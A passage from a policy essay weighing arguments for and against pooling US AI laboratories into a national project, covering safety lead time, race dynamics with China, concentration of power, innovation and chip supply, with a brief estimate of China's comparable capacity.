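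Safety is the argument that depends most directly on pooling. Competing laboratories have a reason to skip tests to avoid falling behind. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. If pooling saves about 11 months, the project could spend roughly that long on safety, as long as its rivals don't speed up in response.

Others want public control for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Neither proposal requires a race or one giant training run.

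### The case against

If the United States declares that the purpose of its project is to win a race, China could respond by starting its own project or attacking the American one. Because of this danger, Aschenbrenner proposes sharing the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own programmes. But China would have to believe this offer while the United States was secretly building what it asked China to give up. Gibbons thinks the Manhattan Project comparison is misguiding policy and that the US government needs "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, both of which a race would reduce.

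Many critics worry most about concentrated power. Lichtenberg reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned in June that nationalisation would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in a social credit system like China's. Harris and Harris, who want a secure project, also warn that existing checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence.

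Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear strike, and notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that power. The comparison weakens Aschenbrenner's case, because a national project would move decisions about AGI from several chief executives to one government, and perhaps to one person in it. Separate companies can at least expose each other's mistakes.

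The third objection is the loss of private innovation. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer treats calls for public control as the latest in a series that has accompanied every major technological revolution. Past debates don't prove that this one is the same, but the objection has some support in the fact that Anthropic took the lead despite having had less computing power than OpenAI. If the government had merged the laboratories in 2025, it would probably have backed the methods of whichever one was leading then.

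A merger could also cut off the money that pays for the chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, and lenders finance new data centres because they expect such income to grow. If the project withdrew commercial AI products to free chips for training, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue.

Security is a better argument for protecting the laboratories than for merging them. Harris and Harris list steps the government could take immediately without a national project, and the government could also make such protection a condition of military contracts. The case for pooling depends on whether a lead of about a year would be decisive and whether a government would use it for safety. If a rival came close to AI that could do most AI research without people, a year's lead would matter far more than it does now, and the case for pooling would be much stronger.

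### The same calculation for China

China would run out of advanced chips long before it ran out of money. If it spent 0.8% of national output, the share the US spent on Apollo, it would have roughly $150 billion a year. Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026, 1.5 million chips at about $20,000 each, would cost only $30 billion. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports the commission's view that export controls are keeping China's military behind.

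Pooling existing chips would achieve more. The industry ministry reports 2.6 million H100e nationwide, about 1.5 times what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, these chips could do 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or half that if the older chips had to train in 16 bits. Even the lower figure is more than 20 times the estimate for Grok 3. But the chips come from several makers and are scattered over many sites, so a real run would be far smaller.

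Harris and Harris suggest that China's large infrastructure investments could be a first move towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence project, but they are equally consistent with the government's stated economic aims for them. An order reserving several of the largest campuses in Ulanqab and Horinger for one developer's model would be better evidence of a national project.
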